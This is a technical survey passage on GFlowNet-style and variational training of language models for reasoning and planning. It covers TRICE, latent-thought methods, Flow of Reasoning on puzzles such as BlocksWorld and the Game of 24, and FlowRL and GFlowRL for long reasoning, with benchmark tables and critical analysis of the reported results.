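The TRICE experiments used a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 and trained only a set of vectors placed before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, without voting, on GSM8K and on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no reasoning | 70.4 | 19.4 |
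| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 |
| TRICE, starting from the model's own chains | 72.8 | 74.7 |
| TRICE, starting from chains in the dataset | 76.7 | 77.7 |

Rejection sampling draws four new chains per question and trains on the correct ones. TRICE outperforms it on BIG-Bench Hard but not on GSM8K, so the results only partly support Phan and colleagues' conclusion that TRICE is better. TRICE did improve faster during training. By the end, it had found a valid chain for about 99% of the GSM8K training questions, compared with 80% for STaR.

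They attribute STaR's neglect of hard questions to its objective. STaR roughly maximises P(y | x), whose gradient is the gradient of log P(y | x) multiplied by P(y | x), so questions the model rarely solves have little influence. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that GRPO instead multiplies the gradient of log P(y | x) by √(P/(1 − P)), where P is P(y | x), and describe this as a bias towards easier questions.

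However, the gradient of log P itself shrinks as P approaches 1. Suppose one logit determines the success rate P. Its update is 1 − P when training maximises log P, P(1 − P) when it maximises P, and √(P(1 − P)) with GRPO. At a success rate of 1%, these are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.10. At 50% they are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50, and at 99% they are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.10. GRPO and maximising P therefore both give the largest updates to questions of medium difficulty, and only maximising log P gives the largest updates to the hardest ones.

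### Training a second model that sees the answer

Zhou and colleagues bring back a trained sampler for the expectation step. It sees the question and a correct answer, and writes a chain that connects them. The standard way to train such a sampler is to maximise the evidence lower bound, the right side of

log P(y | x) ≥ Σ_h π(h | x, y) log P(y | x, h) − KL(π(h | x, y) ‖ P(h | x))

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from π to the true posterior. As in infilling, the bound is the KL-penalised objective with β = 1, so maximising it on fresh samples is equivalent to trajectory balance.

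In pilot experiments this training went wrong because a sampler that sees the answer can copy it into the chain. Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced KL(π ‖ P(h | x, y)), which the evidence lower bound minimises, with the forward KL divergence, KL(P(h | x, y) ‖ π). The reasoning model writes chains from the question alone. The sampler, which has the answer in its prompt, learns to imitate these chains, giving more weight to those that more often lead to correct answers. The sampler is less likely to learn to copy the answer because the reasoning model wrote the chains without seeing it.

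The data were about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with solutions from stronger models. The trained sampler wrote eight new solutions per problem, and the final model learned from the best of these together with the original. Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way scored an average of 55.7% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% when trained on the original solutions alone. The score fell to 48.2% when the sampler did not see the answer, so the gain does not come just from having more solutions. The gain was 4.2 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter model, although the larger model came from a different family and started from an instruction-tuned version.

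The weights in this method are only loosely Bayesian. The correct weight for a sampled chain includes P(h | x)/π(h | x, y), which is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 0.99, the product over 5,000 tokens is about 10⁻²². Zhou and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 0.99 in this example. This makes training stable, but the factor becomes nearly the same for chains that the model would plausibly write and chains that it would not.

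*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) applies the same loop to ordinary training text rather than answers. It treats the text as the outcome y of thoughts h that its author did not write down. A model proposes several such thoughts, and the method keeps one with probability proportional to P(h) · P(y | h)/π(h | y). This favours simple thoughts that predict the text well. Dividing by π(h | y) corrects for thoughts that the model proposes too often.

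### Chains of thought about images

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, applied Hu and colleagues' subtrajectory loss to questions about images, where chains run to about a thousand tokens. The sampler's only inputs are the image and the question. The researchers scored the answer after every eighth token rather than at every possible stopping point and interpolated the scores in between, which cut a thousand evaluations to about 125.

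In early attempts, the sampler collapsed into producing meaningless text that had a high probability. The fix was to compare each sampled chain with one from a stronger model, such as GPT-4o, and discard the sampled chain if it scored too low. This stabilises training but removes the guarantee that the sampler will match its target, because the loss no longer corrects the sampler when it produces low-scoring chains too often.

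The published comparison with GRPO also combines the effect of training with the effect of a new way of choosing answers. Sun and colleagues sample five or ten chains, then choose the answer whose chains have the highest average length-adjusted probability. All rows below use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as the base model. MathVista tests mathematics with pictures, and MMMU tests college-level subjects.

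| Method | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no reasoning | 63.7 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 47.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.7 | 50.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, new answer selection | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| GFlowNet, best single sample | 62.2 | 47.3 |
| GFlowNet, new answer selection | 68.4 | 54.9 |

If selection keeps only the answer with the highest probability, the GFlowNet does no better than the untrained model. When both use the new selection, the GFlowNet beats supervised fine-tuning by about four points on MathVista and three on MMMU. These differences are a fairer estimate of the benefit of training than the gap of six or seven points to GRPO. The new selection also helped the GFlowNet much more than the supervised model, as one would expect if the GFlowNet's chains are more varied.

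### Hidden thoughts without words

Later work applies GFlowNet losses to longer written solutions, in methods such as FlowRL and GFlowRL, and to latent reasoning, which does not use words. A language model normally converts its internal state into a token at every step. In latent reasoning, it instead feeds the state, a vector of numbers, back in as the next input, and produces words only for the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two common designs. COCONUT gradually replaces parts of a written chain with such vectors during training, while CODI trains the model to compress its own written reasoning into them. In both, the vectors follow deterministically from the question, so there is no distribution over reasoning chains.

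Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, make the vectors random. At each step the model either stops and answers, or draws the next vector from a normal distribution whose mean and variance it computes from the question and the earlier vectors. The score of a sequence of T vectors is

R(h) = (correctness + typical token probability of y) · exp(−λT)

where λ sets the penalty for each extra step. The loss is again Hu and colleagues' version of subtrajectory balance, with probability densities in place of token probabilities. It gives more weight to stretches where the next vector is more uncertain. The answer affects only the score, so the sampler works on new questions.

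With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the strongest competitor on average across three sets of mathematics and data problems was *ReGuLaR* (2026), which also samples hidden vectors but trains them with an evidence lower bound.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Hidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.5 | 12.3 |
| ReGuLaR | 55.6 | 2.0 |
| Trajectory balance | 56.8 | 7.5 |
| Latent Thought Flow | 59.7 | 1.9 |

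With an 8-billion-parameter model, the new method beat ReGuLaR by 2.7 points. The comparison with written reasoning is much less convincing. When the same model wrote out its reasoning, it scored only 19% on a version of GSM8K, although it scored 89% on another set of word problems. Written chains averaged 120 to 122 steps for every model and dataset, which suggests that a length limit cut them off. The new method scored 17% on the harder MATH problems with a single hidden vector.

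Unlike the score for written text, the score for vectors has no counterpart of π_ref(h | x), so it does not favour vectors that the model would normally produce. It stays positive however far a vector is from anything meaningful, and unless it falls off fast enough, its integral over an unbounded space is infinite, so no normalised target exists. Zou and colleagues address the practical problem by using written solutions to anchor the vectors during training, but through a separate loss that is not part of the score.

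*Thinking Without Words* (2026) takes a middle course by using a small vocabulary of new tokens that have no prior meaning. The model first proposes sequences of these tokens with a written chain of thought as a guide, then trains on them, and then learns to produce them from the question alone. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) gives up part of the saving from amortisation because it runs what amounts to a new round of variational inference for each question, alternating between writing a solution and adjusting a hidden vector to fit it.

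### Reason or rationalisation?

A chain such as "The answer is 5" can make 5 a very likely answer without giving any reason for it. The posterior penalises such chains only through the factor π_ref(h | x), which is small if the model would be unlikely to write the chain without knowing the answer.

Before settling on MCMC, Phan and colleagues trained a sampler that was given the answer, and it failed to account for this factor. At first it tended to write empty chains. With more careful tuning, it reasoned just as the model would have done without the answer, mistakes included, and then appended the correct result. Its KL divergence from the model's ordinary reasoning was only 0.61 up to the final answer, but 42.5 in the final part.

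These numbers show that the sampler was far from the posterior. If each chain fully determines whether the answer is y, the exact posterior has a total KL divergence of −log P(y | x) from ordinary reasoning. That is 0.7 for a question that the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 1% of the time. A total of 43 would correspond to a question that it solves about once in 5 × 10¹⁸ attempts.

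Exact sampling would not remove every bad chain, because a model's ordinary reasoning includes lucky guesses. Suppose that a model reasons soundly on 30% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, a fifth of the guesses are right, so 32% of the chains with correct answers are unsound. With two options the share is 54%, and with open-ended arithmetic it is close to zero. This fits the finding by Zelikman and colleagues that yes-or-no tasks produced many poor chains, and that some correct CommonsenseQA answers came with circular arguments, which asserted that the chosen option had the property in the question.

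Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling chains of thought at a higher temperature, which makes them more varied, produced more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. Training on these chains harmed the model, and in arithmetic the written steps became nonsensical. Phan and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1, also saw correct answers with bad reasoning, but their model still improved on most tasks. They suggest this is because their stronger base model wrote better chains from the start.

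The two tasks from 2023 support opposite answers to this question. In the film task, two phrases, "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience", made up 52% of the reasons for subjective sentences. The first was also among the most common reasons for objective ones. Such phrases work more like a code for the label than an explanation of why it applies. In the arithmetic task, the chain does produce the answer, since the calculator's results feed into later steps and mistakes carry through. For 7 + 3 + 4 − 9 + 9, the trained model left out the last 9 and arrived at 5 instead of 14.

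The formula π_ref(y | x, h) does not generally settle whether the chain h matters, because the model also sees the question x and may ignore the chain. A direct test is to change h and see whether y changes. In TRICE the last line of the chain is the answer, so the test has to change the earlier steps. Such interventions are even more important for hidden vectors, which nobody can read. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) first measures how closely the vectors correspond to written reasoning steps, then alters them to test whether the output changes predictably.

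## Can it find many different plans for one problem?

A plan is a sequence of actions, such as the moves that solve a puzzle. A model can choose actions much as it chooses tokens, but each action changes the state of some world, and different sequences can lead to the same state. The states therefore form a graph whose branches can merge, whereas partial texts form a tree because each has a single predecessor. *Flow of Spans* (2026) notes that problems with this graph structure originally motivated GFlowNets and are where the method is most novel.

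### When routes merge

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each number once, to make 24. Each action replaces two numbers with one, and the state is the set of numbers left. If every intermediate result must be a whole number, two formulas work for 3, 4, 6 and 11: 3 + 4 + 6 + 11 and 6 × (11 − 3 − 4). The player can carry out the first in 18 different orders and the second in three, so the puzzle has 21 correct plans. Some plans pass through the same states. For example, adding 3 and 6 and then 4 and 11 leaves 9 and 15, as does doing the two additions in the opposite order.

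On such a graph, trajectory balance needs the backward policy, the factor that is always 1 for text. Write s₀, s₁ … sₙ for the states and aₜ for the action that leads from sₜ₋₁ to sₜ. The residual becomes

log Z + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ₋₁) − log R(sₙ) − Σ log P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ)

The backward policy P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ) gives a probability to each state that could have come just before sₜ. If the residual is zero for every plan, each plan's probability is R(sₙ)/Z times the product of its backward probabilities. The products for all plans that end in sₙ sum to 1, so the total probability of ending in sₙ is R(sₙ)/Z, however many plans lead there.

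In the Game of 24, every correct plan ends in the same state, the single number 24, so the reward determines how often the sampler succeeds and the backward policy determines how varied its correct plans are. *Flow of Reasoning* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a uniform backward policy, which treats every possible previous state as equally likely. In the example, eight pairs of numbers can come just before 24, and seven of them belong to the sum, so an exact sampler would use the sum in 87.5% of its correct plans. A backward policy that gave the remaining pair, 4 and 6, a probability of one half would make the two formulas equally common.

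The other option is to count the whole history as part of the state, which turns the graph back into a tree. *GFlowVLM* (Kang, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) does this for games and household tasks, and *Proof Flow* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does it for mathematical proofs. Ho and colleagues explain that learning a backward policy for proofs would be difficult and would add a source of instability. On a tree, though, an outcome gets more probability the more plans lead to it. An outcome reached by a thousand plans would get a thousand times the probability of an equally good outcome reached by one. The sum would get 18/21 of the probability here, or 86%, which is close to the uniform result only by chance.

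### How Flow of Reasoning trains a planner

BlocksWorld is a puzzle about rearranging stacks of coloured blocks, one block at a time. The state is a description of the current arrangement. Given this description and the goal, Llama-3-8B generates an action such as "pick up the red block", and π(a | s) is the probability it assigns to that text. A language model then generates the next arrangement. The prompt doesn't include earlier actions, so two plans that reach the same arrangement continue from the same prompt. Strictly, the state must also include the step number, because a GFlowNet's graph can't contain loops, and picking a block up and putting it back returns to an earlier arrangement.

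In one problem, an orange block sits on a blue block, which sits on a red one, and the goal is to put the red block on the blue one. Any six-step plan starts by moving the orange block to the table and lifting the blue one. The blue block can then go on the table or on the orange block, and the red block goes on the blue one. If there are no other blocks, these are the only two six-step plans. The trained model sampled them with probabilities of 0.47 and 0.46, close to the even split expected for plans with similar rewards.

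The reward for a BlocksWorld plan is

R = 100 · [1 if the plan reaches the goal] + 1.5 · Σ (−1/log P(aₜ))

where P(aₜ) is the probability that the language model gives to each action. The second part gives some guidance when no plan succeeds. It also has a flaw, because −1/log P grows without limit as P approaches 1. An action with probability 0.99 adds 149 to the reward, more than reaching the goal does. Yu and colleagues found that giving this part too much weight reduced accuracy.

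Training uses the log-variance loss, which estimates Z from several plans for the same problem. Random sampling rarely finds a successful plan, so the method adds other sources of training plans:

- Some actions come from a tempered version of the policy or from random choice.
- Local search takes the best plan in each batch, deletes its last few steps and fills them in with random legal actions. It keeps a new plan only if its reward is higher than the original's. No language model has to choose these actions, so the search is quick.
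- The replay buffer favours past plans with high rewards.

### Results on BlocksWorld

Yu and colleagues divided the problems into three groups by the minimum number of steps required, trained on 15 from each group, and tested on the remaining 15, 42 and 99. They sampled 8, 20 or 40 plans per problem, depending on the group, and counted a problem as solved if at least one plan worked. Diversity is the average number of different correct plans per solved problem, so it is at least 1. To measure a method's creativity, they pooled the correct plans from all methods and calculated the percentage that only that method found.

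| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | Diversity, 6 steps | Creativity, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 5 examples | 68.9 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 1.02 | 0.0 |
| RAP (tree search) | 100.0 | 92.9 | 69.7 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.9 | 54.0 | 42.1 | 1.12 | 0.0 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 46.7 | 44.4 | 24.6 | 1.08 | 3.2 |
| Supervised, then token-level GFlowNet | 48.9 | 44.4 | 40.7 | 1.05 | 0.0 |
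| o1-preview | 100.0 | 95.2 | 78.8 | – | – |
| o1-mini | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 | 1.05 | 2.4 |
| Flow of Reasoning | 100.0 | 98.4 | 78.4 | 1.33 | 9.5 |

The supervised row uses nucleus sampling, which ignores the least likely tokens and worked better than plain sampling on the longer problems. The token-level GFlowNet is Hu and colleagues' method. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model from 2024, solved more of the six-step problems than Flow of Reasoning did, but its plans were less varied. Diversity would be 1.33 if a third of the solved problems yielded two plans and the rest yielded one. That may be close to the maximum for some problems, since the example above has only two plans of the minimum length.

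Much of the improvement in accuracy comes from local search and the extra reward for likely actions. Without local search, accuracy on six-step problems fell from 78.4% to 53.9%. With both removed, it fell to 30.3%, lower than with supervised fine-tuning. Diversity was still 1.17 then, slightly above every baseline, so the loss may contribute more to diversity than to accuracy.

The comparison of running times also depends on how many attempts you count. Generating one six-step plan took 14 seconds with Flow of Reasoning and 466 seconds with RAP. But RAP's accuracy appears to come from one run per problem, while Flow of Reasoning had 40 attempts, which take about 560 seconds in total. Training Flow of Reasoning took 6,833 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, compared with 1,741 for PPO and 196 for supervised fine-tuning.

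Larger models did even better. Qwen2.5-72B reached 90.1% on the six-step problems with a diversity of 1.46. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on four-step problems and tested it on six-step ones, it solved 65.7% of them, compared with 28.3% for supervised fine-tuning and 34.3% for RAP.

### Five other tasks

The other tasks used between 15 and 50 training problems. The pocket Rubik's Cube has two blocks along each edge, and every test position can be solved in at most four moves. 1D-ARC contains one-dimensional versions of ARC puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change. ProntoQA problems require short logical deductions. The competing methods in the table below use the same 8-billion-parameter model, and a problem again counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

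| Task | Best rival | Rival's diversity | Flow of Reasoning | Diversity | Creativity | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 29.0 | 1.18 | 48.0 | 1.30 | 29.2 | 94.0 (o1-mini) |
| Pocket Rubik's Cube | 4.9 | – | 10.9 | 1.29 | 82.6 | 1.1 (GPT-4) |
| 1D-ARC | 39.5 | 1.04 | 50.4 | 1.17 | 21.7 | 40.0 (GPT-4o) |
| GSM8K | 52.7 | 1.13 | 57.4 | 1.26 | – | – |
| ProntoQA | 88.9 | – | 88.7 | – | – | 89.0 (GPT-4o) |

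On the Game of 24, GPT-4o without any special training scored 59% for accuracy, 1.61 for diversity and 49.4% for creativity, all higher than Flow of Reasoning. The creativity score also depends on which methods are compared. Flow of Reasoning's 82.6% for creativity on the Rubik's Cube mostly reflects how few positions the other methods solved. On GSM8K, where each action is a sub-question, people judged whether solutions to 50 problems differed in meaning. Adding a separate model that grades each step raised accuracy on GSM8K to 62.6%.

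Each ProntoQA question has only one valid chain of deductions, so there are no different plans to find. On questions about animals, like those in training, the method was no better than STaR. On questions about numbers, it scored 63.1%, compared with 50.1% for STaR, but the whole chain was correct in only 28.9% of cases.

The Game of 24 sampler was far from its target on most new puzzles. A plan's reward is the product of the probabilities that the untrained model gives to its steps, plus 100 if the plan succeeds. Those products add up to at most one over all plans, so an exact sampler would succeed on at least 99% of single attempts. The trained model solved only 48% of new puzzles, with 20 attempts at each.

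In *Do GFlowNets Transfer?*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training helps with a different goal. They trained Llama models of three sizes on 20 Game of 24 problems, then asked them to make 42 instead, again with 20 attempts per puzzle. The table shows the percentage of 50 puzzles solved, averaged over nine sampling settings.

| Model | 24, before | 24, after | 42, before | 42, after |
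|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6 | 24 | 13 | 18 |
| 3 billion | 17 | 34 | 19 | 18 |
| 8 billion | 21 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

Variety also rose slightly for 24 but did not improve notably for 42. The two larger models seem to have learned ways of reaching 24 in particular, a narrower skill than searching for any given number.

### Games, household tasks and proofs

Kang and colleagues trained LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. At each step it receives a picture and a record of past actions, writes its reasoning and picks the next action. In NumberLine, the model adds or subtracts one until a number matches a target. In ALFWorld, it carries out simulated household tasks, such as heating food and putting it somewhere, in at most 35 steps. The PPO figures below are for the version that also received its past actions, and the GFlowNet figures are for on-policy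 training with subtrajectory balance.

| Task | Supervised | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumberLine, 0 to 5 | 24.8 | 90.3 | 100.0 |
| NumberLine, 10 to 50 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Blackjack | 23.1 | 41.0 | 41.7 |
| ALFWorld | 17.1 | 22.1 | 26.1 |
| ALFWorld, new scenes | 3.3 | 6.1 | 12.3 |

In ALFWorld, the GFlowNet found 1.40 different correct solutions on average in 16 attempts, compared with 1.11 for PPO. Adding correct plans to the training data raised accuracy on the larger numbers in NumberLine from 7.0% to 16.7%, a benefit of off-policy training. The method needed supervised fine-tuning first, and without it accuracy on the smaller numbers was only 23%.

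However, these policies cannot be sampling in proportion to the stated reward. In NumberLine the reward is 100/(distance from the target + 1), so stopping one short of the target earns half as much as reaching it. Every route to the target passes through a point one short of it, so a policy that sampled exactly in proportion to the reward would succeed at most two-thirds of the time. A success rate of 100% means that the policy favours successful plans much more than proportional sampling would. This is good for solving the task, but it makes the result weak evidence for proportional sampling.

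The plain trajectory balance condition assumes that an action always has the same result, but in Blackjack the result also depends on the cards. If a player stands on the same hand twice, winning once and losing once, the actions have the same probability but the rewards are 20 and 10⁻¹⁰. The two residuals differ by 26, so no policy can bring the loss to zero on both.

Ho and colleagues applied trajectory balance to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each action is a tactic, a command that transforms what remains to be proved. A completed proof gets a reward of 1, an invalid command gets about 10⁻⁷ or less, and a valid but unfinished proof gets a score from an existing proof model. They trained a small model on 1,000 theorems with proofs of at most three steps and included the known proof in every batch.

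The original model proved four of 20 other theorems when given 30 seconds to search for each proof. Supervised fine-tuning and the GFlowNet both raised this to nine. Both scores are the best from repeated evaluations on these 20 theorems during training, so they somewhat overstate performance. Training with a replay buffer became unstable about halfway through. This small experiment gives no reason to prefer a GFlowNet to supervised fine-tuning when correct proofs are available, and Ho and colleagues had not yet run a comparison with PPO.

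### Many solutions as training data

Varied solutions can also be useful for training another model. The full two-dimensional ARC puzzles suit this because many sequences of grid edits can produce the same correct answer (*ARCLE*, 2024). In *Solution Augmentation for ARC Problems Using GFlowNet*, Hwang et al. (2025) trained a GFlowNet to generate such sequences, with a reward designed to favour human-like steps. The method needs only a puzzle's example grids, so nobody has to write solutions first.

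The method produced more than 100,000 sequences per puzzle in under an hour. The number of new sequences grew roughly with the logarithm of the number generated, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about as many as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the sequences improved its accuracy by 28.6%. For comparison, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) used a language model both to propose answers and to score them, and solved 71.6% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles at about two cents per puzzle.

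Good sequences are hard to find at first because there are so many possible edits. *ARCTraj* (2025), which presents a dataset of recorded human solutions, describes using them to guide a GFlowNet towards high-reward regions. The calculator arithmetic experiment needed similar help from worked solutions.

### Longer and more open-ended plans

Most of these puzzles are small enough to solve by brute force. The pocket cube has nine possible moves at each step, so there are 6,561 sequences of four moves. The Game of 24 has at most 3,888 sequences of operations for four given numbers. Yu and colleagues used a Python program to generate correct plans for training on the Game of 24, and their reward for the cube uses the exact number of moves still needed to solve it. The experiments therefore test whether a language model can learn to sample varied plans that a conventional program can already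 find and check.

ALFWorld is closer to a realistic task, and success rates there have risen a lot since GFlowVLM's 26%. *RewardFlow* (2026) reports 84.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because GFlowVLM had to work from images, but *RewardFlow*'s result shows that a high success rate does not require a GFlowNet. *RewardFlow* and *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) also organise states into a graph, but they use it to estimate which actions helped an agent succeed, and then train for higher reward. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization* (2025) trains a planner for tool use with "Flow-GRPO", which maximises reward with a small KL penalty and, despite its name, has no connection with flow networks.

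Even these tasks are fairly short. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) limits agents to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The graph is also harder to use when an agent searches for information. *RewardFlow* notes that retrieved passages vary with the query's wording, so two agents at the same stage of a search may never see identical text. Someone then has to decide which states count as the same, and this choice affects how a GFlowNet with a backward policy divides probability among plans.

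A plan for a holiday or a research project has no exact checker either, so its reward would have to come from a person or another model. Yu and colleagues leave ALFWorld and travel planning to future work. They say the method's two main limitations are the resources needed to collect plans and the difficulty of long-range reasoning. In their BlocksWorld experiment, training took about seven and a half minutes per problem for plans of only six steps.

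## What happens with long reasoning in large models?

The samplers of 2023 generated a sentence or a few steps of arithmetic, whereas reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied a GFlowNet loss to responses of up to 8,192 tokens, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In *GFlowRL*, a Microsoft Research project, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the part of the method they considered unstable and trained a model with 235 billion parameters. In both methods, h is the whole response, including the final answer. The stated target is π_ref(h | x) · exp(β r(h))/Z, which is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

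### Why long texts strain the loss

Trajectory balance compares log π(h) with log R(h), and both are sums over tokens. Suppose training has changed the log-probability of the average token by 0.01. This shifts the residual by 0.1 for a ten-token chain of thought and by 80 for an 8,000-token response. The reward term β r(h) is only 15 for a correct answer at the setting Zhu and colleagues use. For long responses, the loss then depends mostly on the response's length and how far the policy has drifted, and much less on whether the answer is correct.

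The gradient grows faster than the residual because it is the residual multiplied by the sum of the gradients of the token log-probabilities. If a text is 100 times longer and the drift per token stays the same, both factors can grow 100-fold, so the gradient can grow 10,000-fold. Zhu and colleagues saw exploding gradients when they used the plain loss on long reasoning. GRPO mostly avoids this problem because it averages over the tokens of each response.

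### The FlowRL loss

With T for the number of tokens in h, the FlowRL loss is

L(h) = w · ( log Z_φ(x) + (1/T) log π(h | x) − β r̂(h) − (1/T) log π_ref(h | x) )²

- log Z_φ(x) is the output of a three-layer network. Its input is the average of the language model's internal representations of the prompt tokens, and its weights start out random.
- The two terms with 1/T together give the average log-ratio per token between the policy and the reference model. Dividing by T keeps this number on the same scale for short and long responses.
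- r̂(h) is the group-normalised reward. The policy writes eight responses to each prompt, and training subtracts their mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, r̂ is 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the others. β is 15.
- w is the importance weight π(h | x)/π_old(h | x), where π_old is the slightly older policy that wrote the response. Training clips w to a narrow range around 1 and treats it as a constant.

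Zhu and colleagues add the importance weights to keep the updates closer to the gradient of the KL divergence. Without the weights, accuracy fell by nearly nine points. Clipping has a large effect on responses this long. If the average token becomes 0.1% more likely, a 5,000-token response becomes about 150 times as likely, so w will often be at one of its limits.

Normalising the reward also changes the target during training, even with β fixed, because the target's sharpness depends on how often the current policy succeeds. The difference in r̂ between a right and a wrong answer is 2.3 when two of eight responses are correct, 2.0 when four are, and 3.0 when seven are.

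### FlowRL's results

For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen2.5 and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, with 16 responses to each problem. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Codeforces is a programming competition site with chess-style ratings. REINFORCE++ is a simpler policy-gradient method.

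| Method | Maths, 7B | Maths, 32B | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 887 | 80.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 31.5 | 27.1 | 30.5 | 1208 | 76.6 |
| PPO | 32.0 | 43.3 | 35.1 | 1403 | 82.3 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 1314 | 80.1 |
| FlowRL | 35.6 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 1549 | 83.3 |

FlowRL's lead in mathematics comes from three of the six benchmarks: MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. On OlympiadBench, for example, the 32B model scored 51.8% with FlowRL and 37.9% with PPO. PPO was ahead on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, by 26.9% to 24.0%. On the easier AMC competition, the 7B model scored about nine to twelve points lower with FlowRL than with the other three methods.

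FlowRL's baselines look weak. GRPO brought the 7B model to 57.1% on MATH500, but Talwar and colleagues got 63.1% from Qwen2.5-7B without further training, just by lowering the sampling temperature. On Minerva, the 32B model scored 27.0% before training and 19.0% after GRPO. Prompts and the way a program extracts the final answer can shift such scores by many points, so part of FlowRL's lead may reflect how well the model learned to present an answer under each method.

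Sampling at a higher temperature changed little. At temperature 1, the 7B model scored 34.6% with FlowRL and 32.4% with GRPO. The choice of β mattered more, with average scores of 31.3%, 34.4%, 35.6% and 35.1% for β of 5, 10, 15 and 30. The conference version, *FlowRL* (2026), adds two tests outside mathematics. On GPQA's science questions, FlowRL scored 36.9% and PPO 33.8%, but both scored 72.1% on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

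### What the learned Z contributed

Liu and colleagues argue that training is too short for the network to learn to estimate Z. The policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only modest changes, while the network starts from random weights and must learn a different value for every prompt in the same few hundred updates.

To test this, they replaced log Z_φ(x) at every step with random noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matched the spread of the learned values. The 7B model averaged 36.19% with noise and 35.63% with the network. At 32B, the noise lowered the average from 48.4% to 44.7%, which is reported only in the appendix. Either the network helps the larger model somewhat, or single runs vary by several points. In both cases, the evidence that Z contributes nothing comes from the smaller model.

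Noise does little harm for a simpler reason too. The group-normalised rewards of the eight responses average zero by construction, so while the policy is near the reference model, the best value of log Z is close to zero for every prompt and the network has almost nothing to learn. Noise of size 1 is also small next to reward terms of around 15.

In plain trajectory balance on fresh samples, a wrong Z leaves the average update unchanged, but after division by length, the same error c adds 2c · ∇E[1/T] to the average gradient, where T is the response length and the expectation is over the policy's responses. Overestimating Z therefore pushes the policy towards longer responses, and underestimating it pushes the policy towards shorter ones.

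The second piece of evidence is that FlowRL's gradients were unstable. In the public log of one run, the gradient norm had a median of about 1,100, but it exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, starting at step 106, and peaked at about 10¹⁷. The average norm was 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL. FlowRL could still learn because training code usually scales down large gradients. The settings that Liu and colleagues list cap the norm at 1, which would reduce nearly every FlowRL gradient to the same norm, whatever its original size.

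Liu and colleagues attribute these explosions to the network, but their comparison of gradient norms leaves out the run with random noise, which would have tested this most directly. A run of GFlowRL without its own clipping step supports their explanation better. Its gradient norm averaged only 0.6, so removing the network, along with the other changes, was enough to bring gradients back to an ordinary size. Kwon and colleagues say that a wrong estimate of Z can also cause mode collapse.

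A learned Z can work at this scale under other conditions. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to sample from the power distribution, a sharpened version of the model's own distribution. It used a similar network, but set the network's initial output near a value computed from the reference model's average token probability, and training was stable. Starting the output at zero instead took about ten more steps and gave similar final accuracy.

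### A batch estimate and a clip

GFlowRL drops the network and estimates Z from the responses that GRPO-style training already generates:

log Ẑ(x) = (1/K) Σ_k [β r(h_k) + log π_ref(h_k | x) − log π_old(h_k | x)]

This is the batch estimate behind the VarGrad loss, with R = π_ref · exp(β r) and K = 16 in the listed settings. Training treats it as a constant. The loss then splits the residual into two parts. The first part, which Liu and colleagues call the flow gap, uses the policy that wrote the responses:

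g(h) = log Ẑ(x) + (1/T) log [π_old(h | x)/π_ref(h | x)] − β r(h)

The second part, (1/T) log(π/π_old), is the change since then, and only this part carries a gradient. Before squaring the sum, training clips g to between −ε_low and ε_high so one extreme response cannot dominate an update. As in FlowRL, an importance weight multiplies the square, but here the weight has only an upper limit.

Two details in the published formulas don't match their description. The estimate of log Z uses log-ratios for the whole response, while the flow gap uses log-ratios per token. If the policy has drifted by 0.02 per token over 5,000 tokens, log Ẑ falls by 100, so every gap hits the lower limit and the reward has no effect. The working code presumably divides by length in both places.

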